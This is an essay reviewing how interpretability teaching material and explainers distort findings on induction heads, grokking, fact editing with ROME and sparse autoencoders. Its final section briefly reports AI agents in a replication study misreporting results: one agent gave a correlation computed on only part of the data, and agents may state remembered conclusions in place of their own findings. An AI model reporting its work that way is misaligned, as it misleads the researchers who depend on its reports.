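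| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B | C |

At position 4, the current token is the second B and the model should predict C. An induction head attends to position 2, which holds the C that followed the first B. By Tsugrii's rule, the head should attend to position 1, because each B follows an A. Copying from there would predict another B. A learner who followed the rule exactly would give high scores to duplicate-token heads, which look for earlier copies of the current token, and low scores to real induction heads.

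Finally, a code example tells learners to look in "layer 2 (where induction heads live in GPT-2)". The circuit needs two layers, but they don't have to be near the start of the model. When StefanHex patched GPT-2, information about the first name moved to the last word around layers 5 and 6, which suggests the matching happens there. The mistake may come from the chapter's diagrams, which label the two halves of the circuit "Layer 1" and "Layer 2". Those labels fit a two-layer model, but GPT-2 has 12 layers.

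### Theorems about induction and grokking

*Mechanistic Interpretability and Circuit Analysis*, a set of online lecture notes, labels results on both induction heads and grokking as theorems, which is about the most certain-sounding label a writer can use.

According to the first theorem, an induction head "requires at least two attention layers". The proof describes how to set the weights of a previous-token head and an induction head so that together they copy the right token. This shows that two layers are enough, but to show that two are necessary, the proof would also have to rule out every one-layer model of a stated type. The type matters because Olsson and colleagues saw the usual jump in in-context learning in a one-layer model with smeared keys.

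A construction like this also can't show that training produces the same circuit. In Anthropic's exercises in the Transformer Circuits Thread, students write the weights of an induction circuit by hand, but the exercises note that such a circuit can use "at least two algorithms". One is the standard explanation. In the other, which Olsson and colleagues suspected in GPT-2, the first head passes on a position instead of a token. Both work in theory, so only research on a trained model can show which of them it uses, if either.

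The second theorem says that, with weight decay, a model "will transition from memorization to generalization" once the generalising solution's lower cost outweighs the memorising solution's head start. The notes define the total loss as

L_total = L_data + λ‖W‖²

where L_data measures the prediction errors, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of weight decay. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the squared weights add up to 100 for a memorising solution and 10 for a generalising one. If both fit the training data equally well, the generalising solution has a total loss 0.9 lower. It is therefore better by this measure, but training may take a very long time to reach it or never get there. The "Proof Outline" deals with this by stating that the model "discovers the generalizing circuit", which is the part that needed proving.

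The notes include code for both topics, but neither example uses a trained model. The first draws an induction stripe by setting three cells of an empty grid to 1 and labels it an ideal pattern. The second builds an untrained network, runs it once on three pairs of numbers, and prints "Grokking demo model is functional." It has no training loop, only a comment describing what the student would see.

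### Do errors in teaching material spread?

The best evidence comes from other fields. In *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery* (2017), Unruh, Shastry and colleagues looked at the top five Google results for each of six searches about PHP, a language for building websites. Nine of the 30 tutorials had a security flaw. In six of those nine, the flaw let an attacker run database commands by typing them into a website.

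The researchers then searched 64,415 open-source projects for code with the same structure as the flawed examples. They checked the 820 matches by hand and found that 117 were vulnerable. Most of these are probably weak evidence of copying, because the matching code was short and programmers could easily have written it without seeing the tutorial. But eight, all in little-known projects, were replicas of code from a single popular tutorial. So some people copy flawed code into their own software, though the study can't show how often. The search also missed copies in which the programmer had added lines between the copied ones.

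In *Failing Grade* (2019), Cassidy, Dimova and colleagues checked how 30 introductory psychology textbooks explain statistical significance. By the usual standard, a result is significant if results at least as extreme would occur less than 5 per cent of the time when there is no real effect. Of the 28 books that covered the topic, 25 explained it incorrectly. Most described a significant result as having a less than 5 per cent probability of being due to chance.

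The probability of getting a significant result when there is no real effect sounds similar to the probability that a significant result is due to chance, but the two can be very different. Suppose researchers run 1,000 studies, and there is a real effect in 100 of them. If they detect 80 of the real effects, and 5 per cent of the other 900 studies give a significant result by chance, they get 125 significant results. Of these, 45 are due to chance, which is 36 per cent.

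The paper's title correctly gives the error rate as 89 per cent "of textbooks that define or explain" significance. The abstract says that the researchers examined 30 textbooks and found that 89 per cent were wrong, but 25 out of 30 is 83 per cent. The blog post *Failing grade, or a C+?* (2019) is less strict and tentatively defends the most common wording.

Cassidy and colleagues cite an earlier study in which all the psychology students tested, and 80 per cent of their research methods teachers, made at least one mistake about statistical significance. They suggest that students may be "accurately recalling incorrect pedagogy". This is plausible, but Cassidy and colleagues didn't test what readers of the textbooks believed, and students could also have learned the mistake in lectures. The textbooks were wrong in very similar ways, perhaps because their writers used similar sources or because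 the mistake is easy to make when writing for beginners.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 working data scientists and surveyed 197 about two tools for understanding models. The tools were SHAP, which scores the importance of each input, and a kind of model that adds up a separate effect for each input. Jude (2020), in a class summary of the paper, reports that the data scientists tended to trust the tools too much. The study wasn't about courses, but beginners have less experience to help them question the plots in a notebook.

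### Lessons that ask learners to test the claim

Some courses give learners a way to check their findings. In arena-in-12-weeks, the companion lesson to ARENA 1.2 has them repeat the search with new random blocks, then shuffle the second copy. The stripe should weaken when the text no longer repeats. A quiz question also asks them to separate the observation that loss falls on the second copy from a hypothesis about which heads cause it. Similarly, one learning objective of Minneker's lecture *Interpretability* (2026) is for students to distinguish evidence that a model represents something from evidence that this representation affects the model's output.

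Another study guide to the ARENA material, *See the circuit, then prove it*, describes an attention pattern as "clue-level evidence, not proof" and asks learners what else they would need. But it gets part of the mechanism wrong, saying that an induction head looks for an earlier token "with same predecessor", the same mistake as in Tsugrii's scoring rule. As with the psychology textbooks, the two writers may have shared a source, or the mistake may be an easy one to make.

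In Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, learners work out for themselves the algorithm a trained model uses, for example to count the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten. They aren't given a pattern to look for, so they can't stop as soon as it appears. The models are tiny and trained on artificial tasks, but this is much closer to real research than following a notebook to a known answer.

Notebooks are arguably safer than prose, because learners who run the code can catch mistakes. StefanHex originally wrote that the two-layer model had no MLPs, but the notebook loaded a model that had them. Anyone who printed the model's components could have noticed the mistake, which StefanHex later corrected in the text. A learner who finds no stripe in layer 2 of GPT-2 can look in another layer by changing one number in Tsugrii's code. Someone who tries Tsugrii's scoring rule on ARENA's two-layer model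 should find that the heads with the clearest stripes score badly.

Code can only expose mistakes about things it measures, however, and learners have to run more than the assigned cells to find them. Rerunning ARENA's two-layer model won't show how much of a large model's in-context learning comes from induction heads.

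## When later corrections do not reach the explainers

A learner who reruns a notebook may find a bug, but won't find out that other researchers have since reinterpreted the result. Two interpretability claims quickly became teaching material: that language models store facts in their middle layers, and that sparse autoencoders find the basic units of a model's internal representations. Later work cast doubt on part of each claim but left the rest intact, so an explainer can mislead readers by repeating the original claim or by treating it as refuted.

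### Tracing a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked which parts of a model supply the answer when it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They mainly studied the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs. In the first, the model reads the prompt normally. In the second, the researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the model will probably get the answer wrong. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal activation to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried information the model needed.

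Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, or nearly half. When Meng and colleagues tested MLPs and attention separately at that token, MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" hypothesised that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject once the model has read its whole name, and that attention later copies the result to the position where the model answers. It also conjectured that a model could store a fact equally well in any of the middle layers.

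To test the hypothesis, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats a matrix in one MLP layer as a lookup table, with subjects as keys and facts about them as values, and writes in a new value for one key. But keys overlap, so an edit to one subject can affect others. Suppose the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0) and the key for the Colosseum is (0.6, 0.8). An edit affects each subject in proportion to the dot product of its key and the direction of the edit. An edit in the direction (1, 0) would affect the Colosseum at 60 per cent strength. ROME would use the direction (1, −0.75) instead. The dot product is still 1 for the Space Needle, but for the Colosseum it is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. A real model has far more subjects, so ROME can only keep the interference small.

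Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert 7,500 false facts, one at a time. The edited model preferred the false answer on nearly every original prompt and on 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, it preferred the true answer 75.4 per cent of the time, down from 78.1 per cent before editing. On average, edits generalised best around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

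However, ROME's calculation does not require the edited layer to have held the old fact. It computes the difference between the layer's current output for a key and the output the researcher wants, and adds that difference. If the conjecture about the middle layers is right, a successful edit at layer 18 is weak evidence that the fact was there before.

### What tracing did not predict

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already completed correctly. Tracing pointed to quite different layers for different facts. Many facts seemed to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that researchers normally edit in this model.

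In one of their examples, noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring the activations around some layer raised it to 0.5, the tracing effect there would be 0.54, because 54 per cent of the lost probability would have been recovered. If editing works by replacing a fact where the model stores it, it should succeed most at the layers with the largest tracing effects for that fact.

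In GPT-J, a larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for that model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

Part of the reason is that ROME left little variation to explain. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five versions of the task, including one where they tried to erase a fact. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing results never explained more than a further 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most in a rather artificial version that used the same noise as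 tracing.

An edit can work in the "wrong" layer because every component adds to the same running total. Suppose layer 17 adds 3 to the score for "Seattle". If an edit makes layer 6 add 8 to the score for "Paris", the model will probably answer "Paris", even though layer 17 still adds to the score for "Seattle". Hase and colleagues suggest that edits override the old information in roughly this way. They summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", which is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture.

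They also object that if layers were interchangeable, researchers should be able to reorder them freely, and they cite an earlier study as evidence that arbitrary swaps badly damage a model. Meng and colleagues had cited the same study in their paper for the opposite claim, that layers can be exchanged with little effect. On their project page, they describe its result more narrowly, saying that swapping *adjacent* layers does little harm. This narrower version is consistent with the damage from arbitrary swaps, but it gives less support to the idea that any middle layer will do.

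| Claim | Standing after the 2023 paper |
|---|---|
| MLPs have an important role in recalling facts. | Unchanged |
| On average, the last token of the subject's name matters most in early to middle layers. | Unchanged |
| Early to middle layers are a good place to edit. | Still true on average |
| Tracing a fact shows which layer is best for editing it. | Not supported in the models tested |
| A successful edit shows that the layer stored the fact. | Does not follow |

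*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* supports the last row with an example where the editing evidence looks strong but the proposed location is clearly wrong.

Hase and colleagues sometimes word their result more strongly than this. They write in the abstract that tracing provides no insight into which MLP layer to edit, and in one passage that the result "seems to fully invalidate" the assumption behind the practice. They are more careful in the discussion, where they say that tracing has been useful, for example in drawing attention to the last token of the name, and that it may answer a different question from editing. They also warn that their results may not hold for other kinds of knowledge or for models larger than GPT-J.

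### Where explainers say facts are stored

Early coverage had already merged two steps of the original work. Synced (2022), an AI news site, described ROME as "capable of locating and editing factual associations". In the paper, causal tracing locates the associations and ROME edits them. The distinction matters because the later correction concerns the link between the two steps, and a reader who thinks one method does both has no reason to question that link.

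Meng and colleagues are also bolder on their project page than in the paper. They present what the paper calls a hypothesis under the words "we discovered two things", the first being that factual associations "can be localized" to MLPs in the middle layers. The page has an update about MEMIT, the group's method for editing thousands of facts, but doesn't mention the paper by Hase and colleagues. Two of the page's authors knew about that paper, because Hase and colleagues thank them for discussing its conclusions. Researchers often stop maintaining a project page once they move on, but newcomers may still start there.

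*But is it really in Rome*, a forum post that tests ROME, warns that "someone could infer too much from the results in the paper". Its writer found the edits more finicky than one might expect, but still hoped they would add some confidence in causal tracing.

A popular video from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown avoids the corrected claim. Sanderson and Sun (2024) write in the text version, *How might LLMs store facts*, that facts "seem to be stored" in MLPs, and they don't name any layers. They show how a neuron could recognise "Michael Jordan" and add "basketball" to the running total, then explain that single neurons in real models rarely work so neatly. Findings about the best layer to edit, including Hase's, don't affect this account.

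The scope is a bigger issue. Sanderson and Sun base the statement about MLPs on *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023). In the second post of that series, the team describes its subject as "the narrow task of recalling the sports played by different athletes". Sanderson and Sun mention the athletes but apply the conclusion to facts in general. The broader conclusion is probably right, since other studies also point to MLPs, but the athlete study alone wouldn't establish it. The video's first chapter title, as listed in Class Central's *How LLMs Might Store Facts*, is "Where facts in LLMs live", which omits the "seem", as titles usually do.

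Some teaching material did include the correction. Zhang (2024), in *Explain AI Models by Locating and Editing Knowledge*, adapted slides by Meng and Bau for a lecture and covered the paper by Hase and colleagues right after the two editing methods. Kowshik and Feucht (2024) also include it in *Factual Association*, class notes on the website of Bau's lab. They first report the finding accurately, saying that tracing gives no insight into which MLP layer is best for overriding a fact.

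Kowshik and Feucht then claim more than the 2023 paper found, saying its experiments show many cases where local edits miss the full breadth of a fact, "leading to incomplete or unintended changes". Hase and colleagues were surprised that edits worked in so many layers, including layers where tracing hadn't found the fact. Kowshik and Feucht thus present an unexplained success as a failure. ROME does have limits, some of which Meng and colleagues list, but they are not what the 2023 paper found. ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction only, so a model edited to give the Space Needle a new location would need a second edit to change its answer about Seattle's landmark.

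Kowshik and Feucht also write that tracing pinpoints the *weights* that influence a fact, but tracing restores activations and does not change the weights. Bau (2026) avoided this mistake when he introduced the method to a class. He explained that researchers who look for information in a network find it "sort of everywhere", and that tracing helps show which of it the network uses to determine an output. The correction does not affect his claim, which is about information flow.

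Some researchers also continued to choose layers by tracing. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports tracing on a two-layer toy model, where the first MLP layer scored higher, and edits that layer. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) follows the same convention to select layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, but it also compares edits in eight bands of layers, using 1,000 facts for each. This comparison is a sensible response to the correction because it tests the choice of layer directly.

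### From storing facts to retrieving them

Other researchers have moved from studying where a model stores a fact to studying how it retrieves one. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, by Geva, Bastings and colleagues, traces information about the subject and the relation through the model to the answer. According to Kowshik and Feucht's account of the results, disabling MLPs across ten layers reduced the attributes present in the model's representation of a subject by about 88 per cent, while disabling attention reduced them by less than 30 per cent. This supports the first row of the table with a different kind of experiment.

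*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that when a model completes a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", several independent mechanisms each add some support for the right answer, and the model sums them. It may therefore be a mistake to ask for the one place where the model stores the Colosseum's location. *Literature Review*, a blog post about the paper by Geva and colleagues, reflects this change and describes recall as "inherently a process, not a fixed match".

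The broad claim about MLPs has survived. In *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) still write that transformers store much of their factual knowledge there, but add that "how they do it is still unclear". They construct MLPs that provably store a given set of facts, rather than searching a trained model for them. The *Glossary* in Taras Tsugrii's textbook is also suitably cautious, describing MLPs as "often hypothesized to store factual knowledge".

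### Interpretable features and true units

Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem, because what they find can be real and useful without being what people say it is. Researchers use them because individual neurons are hard to interpret. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

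A sparse autoencoder represents each set of activations as a sum of feature directions from a learned dictionary, each multiplied by that feature's activity. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the total activity of the features, and the second penalty pushes the autoencoder to use only a few features at a time. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features, and examined one with 4,096 in detail.

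The paper argues that a typical feature is interpretable and that the features explain a non-trivial part of what the layer does. It takes "an agnostic position" on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". It does say that finding similar features in different models suggests they are more than a quirk of one model.

Their three criteria for a useful decomposition don't settle this question either. Researchers should be able to interpret when a feature is active, they should be able to interpret its effects, and the features together should explain much of what the layer does. A dictionary could meet all three without containing the units the model itself computes with.

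Anthropic's summary of the paper makes this distinction easier to miss. Bricken and colleagues write there that they have built "machinery that lets us find these units in small transformer models". The summary specifies that the models are small, but "find" suggests that the units were already there. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) has a similar phrase, "we may be able to recover the network's features". The "may" expresses doubt about whether the method will work, but not about whether the network has one set of features to recover.

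A toy example shows why this matters. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4 when a model reads a question in French.

| Dictionary | Features and directions | Description of the activations | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | French (1, 0); question (0, 1) | 3 × French + 4 × question | 7 |
| Large | The same two, plus French question (0.6, 0.8) | 5 × French question | 5 |

Both dictionaries reproduce the activations exactly, and a person could interpret all three features. The penalty on total activity favours the larger dictionary's description, but that preference is built into the autoencoder and doesn't show whether the model treats "French question" as one thing or two.

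### A third of the features missing

Leask and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same model. According to Lin and Liu, they inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and found that the smaller one lacked about a third of the larger one's features. They also found that features from larger dictionaries could break down into combinations of features from smaller ones, as "French question" does in the toy example.

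Smaller dictionaries miss some features, which is a reason to use a larger one. But some features in a larger dictionary are compounds, so increasing the size doesn't necessarily bring researchers closer to basic units, and the size they choose partly determines which units they find.

None of this makes the features less interpretable. A feature that is active on French questions still is, even if a smaller dictionary doesn't contain it. How much the missing third matters depends on the purpose. A single feature with a reliable effect may be enough for a researcher who wants to change one behaviour. But an incomplete dictionary is a serious problem for someone who wants to show that a model has no feature for deceiving its users, because that feature could be in the missing third.

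In their audit of causal claims, Lin and Liu draw a stronger conclusion from this work. They argue that without a standard set of features, the choice of directions is arbitrary and researchers have no grounds for saying that a single feature causes a behaviour. Neither claim follows from the two findings. Two-thirds of the larger dictionary's features were also in the smaller one, which would be surprising if the choice were arbitrary. And researchers can test the effect of a compound feature by changing it and watching the output, just as a doctor can test a pill with two active ingredients. The test can show that the pill has an effect without showing which ingredient causes it.

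They also list Bricken and colleagues among the researchers who assumed without saying so that features are basic units. The 2023 paper contains no formal list of assumptions but explicitly leaves open whether models are composed of features. It also reports feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary becomes several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. Some of the correction was therefore already in the original paper, but readers dropped it as they repeated the paper's claims.

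### "Fundamental units" in teaching material

Sparse autoencoders reached students quickly. *Introducing Mechanistic Interpretability* (Setpal, 2024), a lecture for a student group at Purdue University, devoted one of its three parts to the paper by Bricken and colleagues four months after the paper appeared. In the same year, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Sanderson and Sun describe sparse autoencoders as a tool that researchers use "to try to extract what the true features are". As in the research papers, the wording is cautious about whether the attempt succeeds but assumes that there are true features to extract.

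More recent material can be worded more firmly. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey that invites new researchers into the field, defines a feature as the "fundamental unit of neural network representations". Tsugrii's *Glossary* calls it the "fundamental unit of meaning in neural representations". Although a definition can't be false in the way a finding can, a newcomer will reasonably infer from these that networks have such units and that researchers can identify them.

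The *Glossary* also has entries on known problems with sparse autoencoders. One is dead features, which never become active and commonly make up 5 to 20 per cent of a dictionary. Another is absorption, where a feature stops responding to some cases because a related feature responds to them instead. A student who looks up only "feature" won't see these entries, and the definition there doesn't account for the problems they describe.

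In the introduction to a company blog post, *A Review of Towards Monosemanticity*, Bronsdon writes that sparse autoencoders "make AI 70% interpretable". The body of the post explains that human raters matched 70 per cent of the features to single concepts. That figure covers the features in one dictionary and doesn't measure how much of what a model does, let alone of AI, is interpretable. Bronsdon also wrongly says that the features came from layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. Lin and Liu made a similar mistake, so a reader who compared the two accounts could wrongly take their agreement as confirmation.

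Two surveys give a better idea of the present state. A heading in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reads "Current decomposition methods lack solid theoretical foundations". Joshua Batson, one of the co-authors, also worked on the paper by Bricken and colleagues, so the criticism comes partly from one of the method's developers.

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues cover dead, duplicated, absorbed and split features, and dictionaries that change when training starts from a different random seed. They treat the relation between interpretation and truth as an open problem. But they credit sparse autoencoders with making it possible to extract features from models with billions of parameters, and they give practical recommendations for using them. An explainer that replaced "these are the model's true units" with "sparse autoencoders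 failed" would misrepresent the survey as badly as one that ignored the problems.

### A correction that reached the page

The text version of Sanderson and Sun's lesson on facts corrects a mistake in the video. To show how a model could fit many features into few dimensions, Sanderson wrote a program that seemed to pack 10,000 directions into 100 dimensions, with every pair between 89 and 91 degrees apart. But some pairs pointed in almost the same or opposite directions, and these were hard to see on the plot. The text version explains the mistake and says that such a tight packing is probably impossible.

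Two random directions in *d* dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√*d*. In 100 dimensions that is 0.1, or about 6 degrees from perpendicular, well outside the one-degree limit. In GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions, the difference is only about half a degree, so the video's general point about large models still holds. The text version adds an estimate from a viewer, Nick Yoder, that GPT-3's space can fit over 40 billion directions at least 85 degrees apart.

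Sanderson and Sun's correction is a good model for correcting an explainer. They put it next to the original demonstration, say what went wrong, and separate the faulty example from the idea it was meant to illustrate. However, they introduced a small new error in the correction by writing that the demonstration used 100,000 directions, when it used 10,000.

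## What new researchers take to be settled, and what keeps claims accurate

An inaccurate explainer does little lasting harm if its readers later learn it was wrong, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do. There appears to be no published survey of which findings interpretability researchers or students consider settled, and no study of how a particular course or explainer changes what people believe. The available evidence is indirect and consists of remarks by experienced researchers, comment threads, and projects that take a contested result for granted.

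### What surveys have asked so far

A survey is often the only way to learn what people believe but don't state, according to *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025). It cites an earlier survey of beliefs among natural language processing researchers, which received 327 valid responses. A similar survey of new interpretability researchers would show what they take to be settled, but the existing surveys cover other topics.

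*From Insights to Actions* (2024) reports a survey of 138 NLP researchers and practitioners on the impact of interpretability research. Of these, 61 per cent did not work on interpretability. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) reports a survey of 43 people on how they choose and evaluate methods for explaining models. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses 123 responses from former fellows of MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, about their jobs, funding and publications.

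ARENA comes closest to studying newcomers, because it surveys everyone before and after its in-person course. In the January and February 2026 course, the 29 participants rated their own competence in mechanistic interpretability, on average, at 3.7 out of 10 beforehand and 7.0 afterward. In the next course, in May and June, the average for 26 participants rose from 3.7 to about 6.4. The published results don't include a test of what participants believed about any finding.

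After the first of these courses, ARENA wrote that the interpretability week had turned participants "from beginners into competent practitioners" who could contribute to research. The evidence was that participants rated themselves more confident, with their ratings for identifying circuits rising from 4.2 to 8.7. They may well have become competent, but self-ratings can't establish that, because someone who had picked up a false belief along with the coding skills would probably also report more confidence.

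ARENA could test this directly with a few more questions, asking participants before and after the course which models researchers have traced the induction circuit in. To find out whether wording matters, it could give half the participants a lesson that names the models and the other half a lesson that doesn't. The main difficulty would be the small number of participants. With 13 people in each group, the difference between three wrong answers and nine would barely be statistically significant, so ARENA would have to combine several courses or recruit online learners.

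The questions would also need careful wording. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that both new and experienced researchers often ask what "mechanistic" means, and traces the word's several meanings to a divide within the interpretability community. Two people could therefore agree that researchers have found a mechanism but mean different things by "mechanism".

### What experienced researchers report

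*Some common confusion about induction heads* contains the clearest report of a specific false belief. The Redwood researcher who wrote it had talked to many people who thought researchers already knew how induction heads work in larger models.

This is good evidence that the belief existed, but not of how common it was, because "many people" is vague and a researcher who has noticed a confusion will tend to remember the people who have it. The report also can't show that explainers were responsible, because some of these people may have read the original papers and merged the two definitions of induction heads themselves.

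Nanda has described something similar about his own work. He and Tom Lieberum wrote the post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), which later became the grokking paper. In a self-review for the forum LessWrong's review of 2022 posts, Nanda said he was proud of the work because it proved that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network, but he thought that people "often overrate it".

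He wrote that people often see grokking as a key insight into how language models learn. He considers this misleading because grokking happens only under special conditions. He also thought people underestimate how much harder it is to interpret even a one-layer language model. His techniques were so specific to modular addition that they were not very useful on real models.

One reader commented under the post with the kind of enthusiasm Nanda had in mind, calling the work some of the most significant in recent years on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Nanda replied that he wouldn't count it as significant alignment work.

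Nanda hears from many newcomers, and he has no obvious motive to exaggerate how much people overrate his own most famous paper. But by then he had moved on to language models and considered work on small algorithmic tasks "largely played out", so he had some reason to steer people away from it. Like the Redwood researcher, he gives an impression rather than a measurement.

The self-review also gives a reason not to infer what researchers believe from what they cite. The paper had over 100 citations in less than a year, but Nanda thought a decent share were "semi-fake", because the paper was cited only to show that mechanistic interpretability exists as a field. Researchers who cited it for that purpose may have had no view on how a network does modular addition.

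Even a good survey might make researchers look more careful than they are in practice. After the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2024), someone asked Nanda which widely accepted ideas in the field were most likely to turn out false. He answered that the hypotheses people "implicitly act as though they're following" differ greatly from what they believe when someone argues with them. His example was the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model's activations are sums of directions that each stand for a concept. He said most researchers would agree, if pressed, that it may be only partly true. A survey would probably collect this more careful answer, so it would also help to look at which ideas researchers build on.

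### From a belief to a research project

Newcomers have to take a lot on trust. Nanda's guide for beginners, *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), recommends spending at most a month on the essentials before starting mini-projects of one to five days. This is sensible advice for an experimental field, but nobody could re-test the main results in a month, so a beginner's first choice of project depends heavily on summaries of other people's work.

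Once a belief has shaped a project, the project is unlikely to test it:

| Belief | What the researcher does | What goes unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a fact shows where to edit it. | Edits the layer with the highest tracing score | Whether edits work as well in other layers |
| Large models contain the two-head induction circuit. | Labels heads by their induction scores | How those heads find the earlier match |
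| Language models learn by grokking. | Designs training to make a model grok | Whether grokking occurs in normal training |
| Similar dictionary directions mean that two models share features. | Reports how similar the directions are | Whether one model's autoencoder works on the other |

Researchers did keep using tracing to choose layers after Hase and colleagues questioned the practice. The induction heads example is plausible, but no particular project is known to have gone wrong this way.

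Under the 2022 post, a self-described layman suggested training a model repeatedly on a small part of its data until it groks the task, and then training it on the rest. Nanda said he would love to see someone try it, but he expected the amount of data that leads to grokking to vary a lot between circuits, so no single amount would make a model grok in general. Because he asked in public, the reader got an answer that a student working alone might have found only after a week of experiments.

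A shared tool can spread an untested assumption more widely. Researchers can test whether two separately trained models have learned the same features by training a sparse autoencoder on each and comparing the directions in the two dictionaries. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) did this for copies of a 70-million-parameter model trained from different random starting points. About 98 per cent of the features had a match with a cosine above 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), so by the usual standard the models had learned the same features.

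But when McCann ran one model's autoencoder on another model's activations, it reconstructed them worse than always guessing the average activation would. The models seemed to use different coordinates. If one model represents "French" as (1, 0) and the other as (0, 1), the first model's autoencoder will use the wrong direction for French. After McCann rotated the second model's activations to line up with the first's, the autoencoder worked almost as well as on its own model.

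In the abstract, McCann treats 98 per cent, which is a share of features, as if it were a cosine in the high 0.9s, although the average cosine was between 0.91 and 0.93. It's also puzzling that the directions match at all, because if the models' coordinates differ by a random rotation, as McCann concludes, directions for the same feature should usually be almost perpendicular. The matches may therefore come from how the autoencoders were trained. Whatever the cause, a high similarity score did not mean that the autoencoder worked on both models.

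Newcomers who rely on an older guide could also easily mistake a goal that researchers no longer agree on for the definition of the field. Nanda's glossary defines mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering neural networks into algorithms that people can understand. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it has moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It now tries to solve problems that bear directly on the safe development of advanced AI, and measures its progress on simpler stand-in tasks. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a programme designed around the debate between the two approaches.

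### Do newcomers correct themselves?

Some false beliefs probably don't last long. People who go on to do research read the original papers, replicate results and talk to colleagues, and any of these can correct an impression they got from an explainer. *Reading Grokking After Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example, though it describes a change of emphasis more than a corrected mistake. Its writer had already published a piece on how transformers learn modular addition, and thought they understood what made the topic interesting. After going back to the original grokking paper, they decided that the most interesting part was how the network learns rather than the arithmetic.

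Reader comments can also help correct errors. A reader of the post on induction-head confusion noticed that its author had written A where he meant B, and the author fixed it. However, the post still defines prefix matching as attention to the first A in the pattern A B … A, whereas an induction head attends to the B that follows. The post was written to clear up such confusion, and five specialists, including Nanda and Olah, had given feedback on drafts.

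Replications are often less independent than they sound. In *Grokking Modular Addition*, Balcells (2024) describes replicating the 2023 grokking paper with another learner after they had worked through most of the ARENA course. Balcells says the notebook "borrows heavily" from ARENA's section on the same experiment, so the replication could easily have inherited any mistaken assumption in that section.

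Even an independent replication may not help with claim drift, because it tests whether a result recurs, while drift often changes what people say the result means. McCann, for example, reproduced the usual high similarity between dictionaries and found the problem only by running a different test.

Finding mistakes in a project's code also takes time and skill. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) evaluated 30 interpretability projects by running their code as well as reading the reports. AI agents had produced ten replications of published work and ten projects on open-ended questions, and people had written the other ten. Over 90 per cent of the projects had at least one reproducibility problem, and 80 per cent had at least one coherence problem, such as a conclusion that rested on too little evidence.

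These percentages sound worse than they are. The researchers ran their automated evaluator three times and counted a check as failed if it failed in any run. Many of the failures were ordinary coding errors, such as missing packages, and the agents often fixed their own a few steps later.

Some failures did affect the findings. In one replication, an AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but the evaluator got 0.72 because the agent had tested only some of the examples. Bai and colleagues also warn that an agent asked to replicate a known paper may rely on the conclusion it remembers instead of its own results. A student who knows what the plot should look like could do the same.

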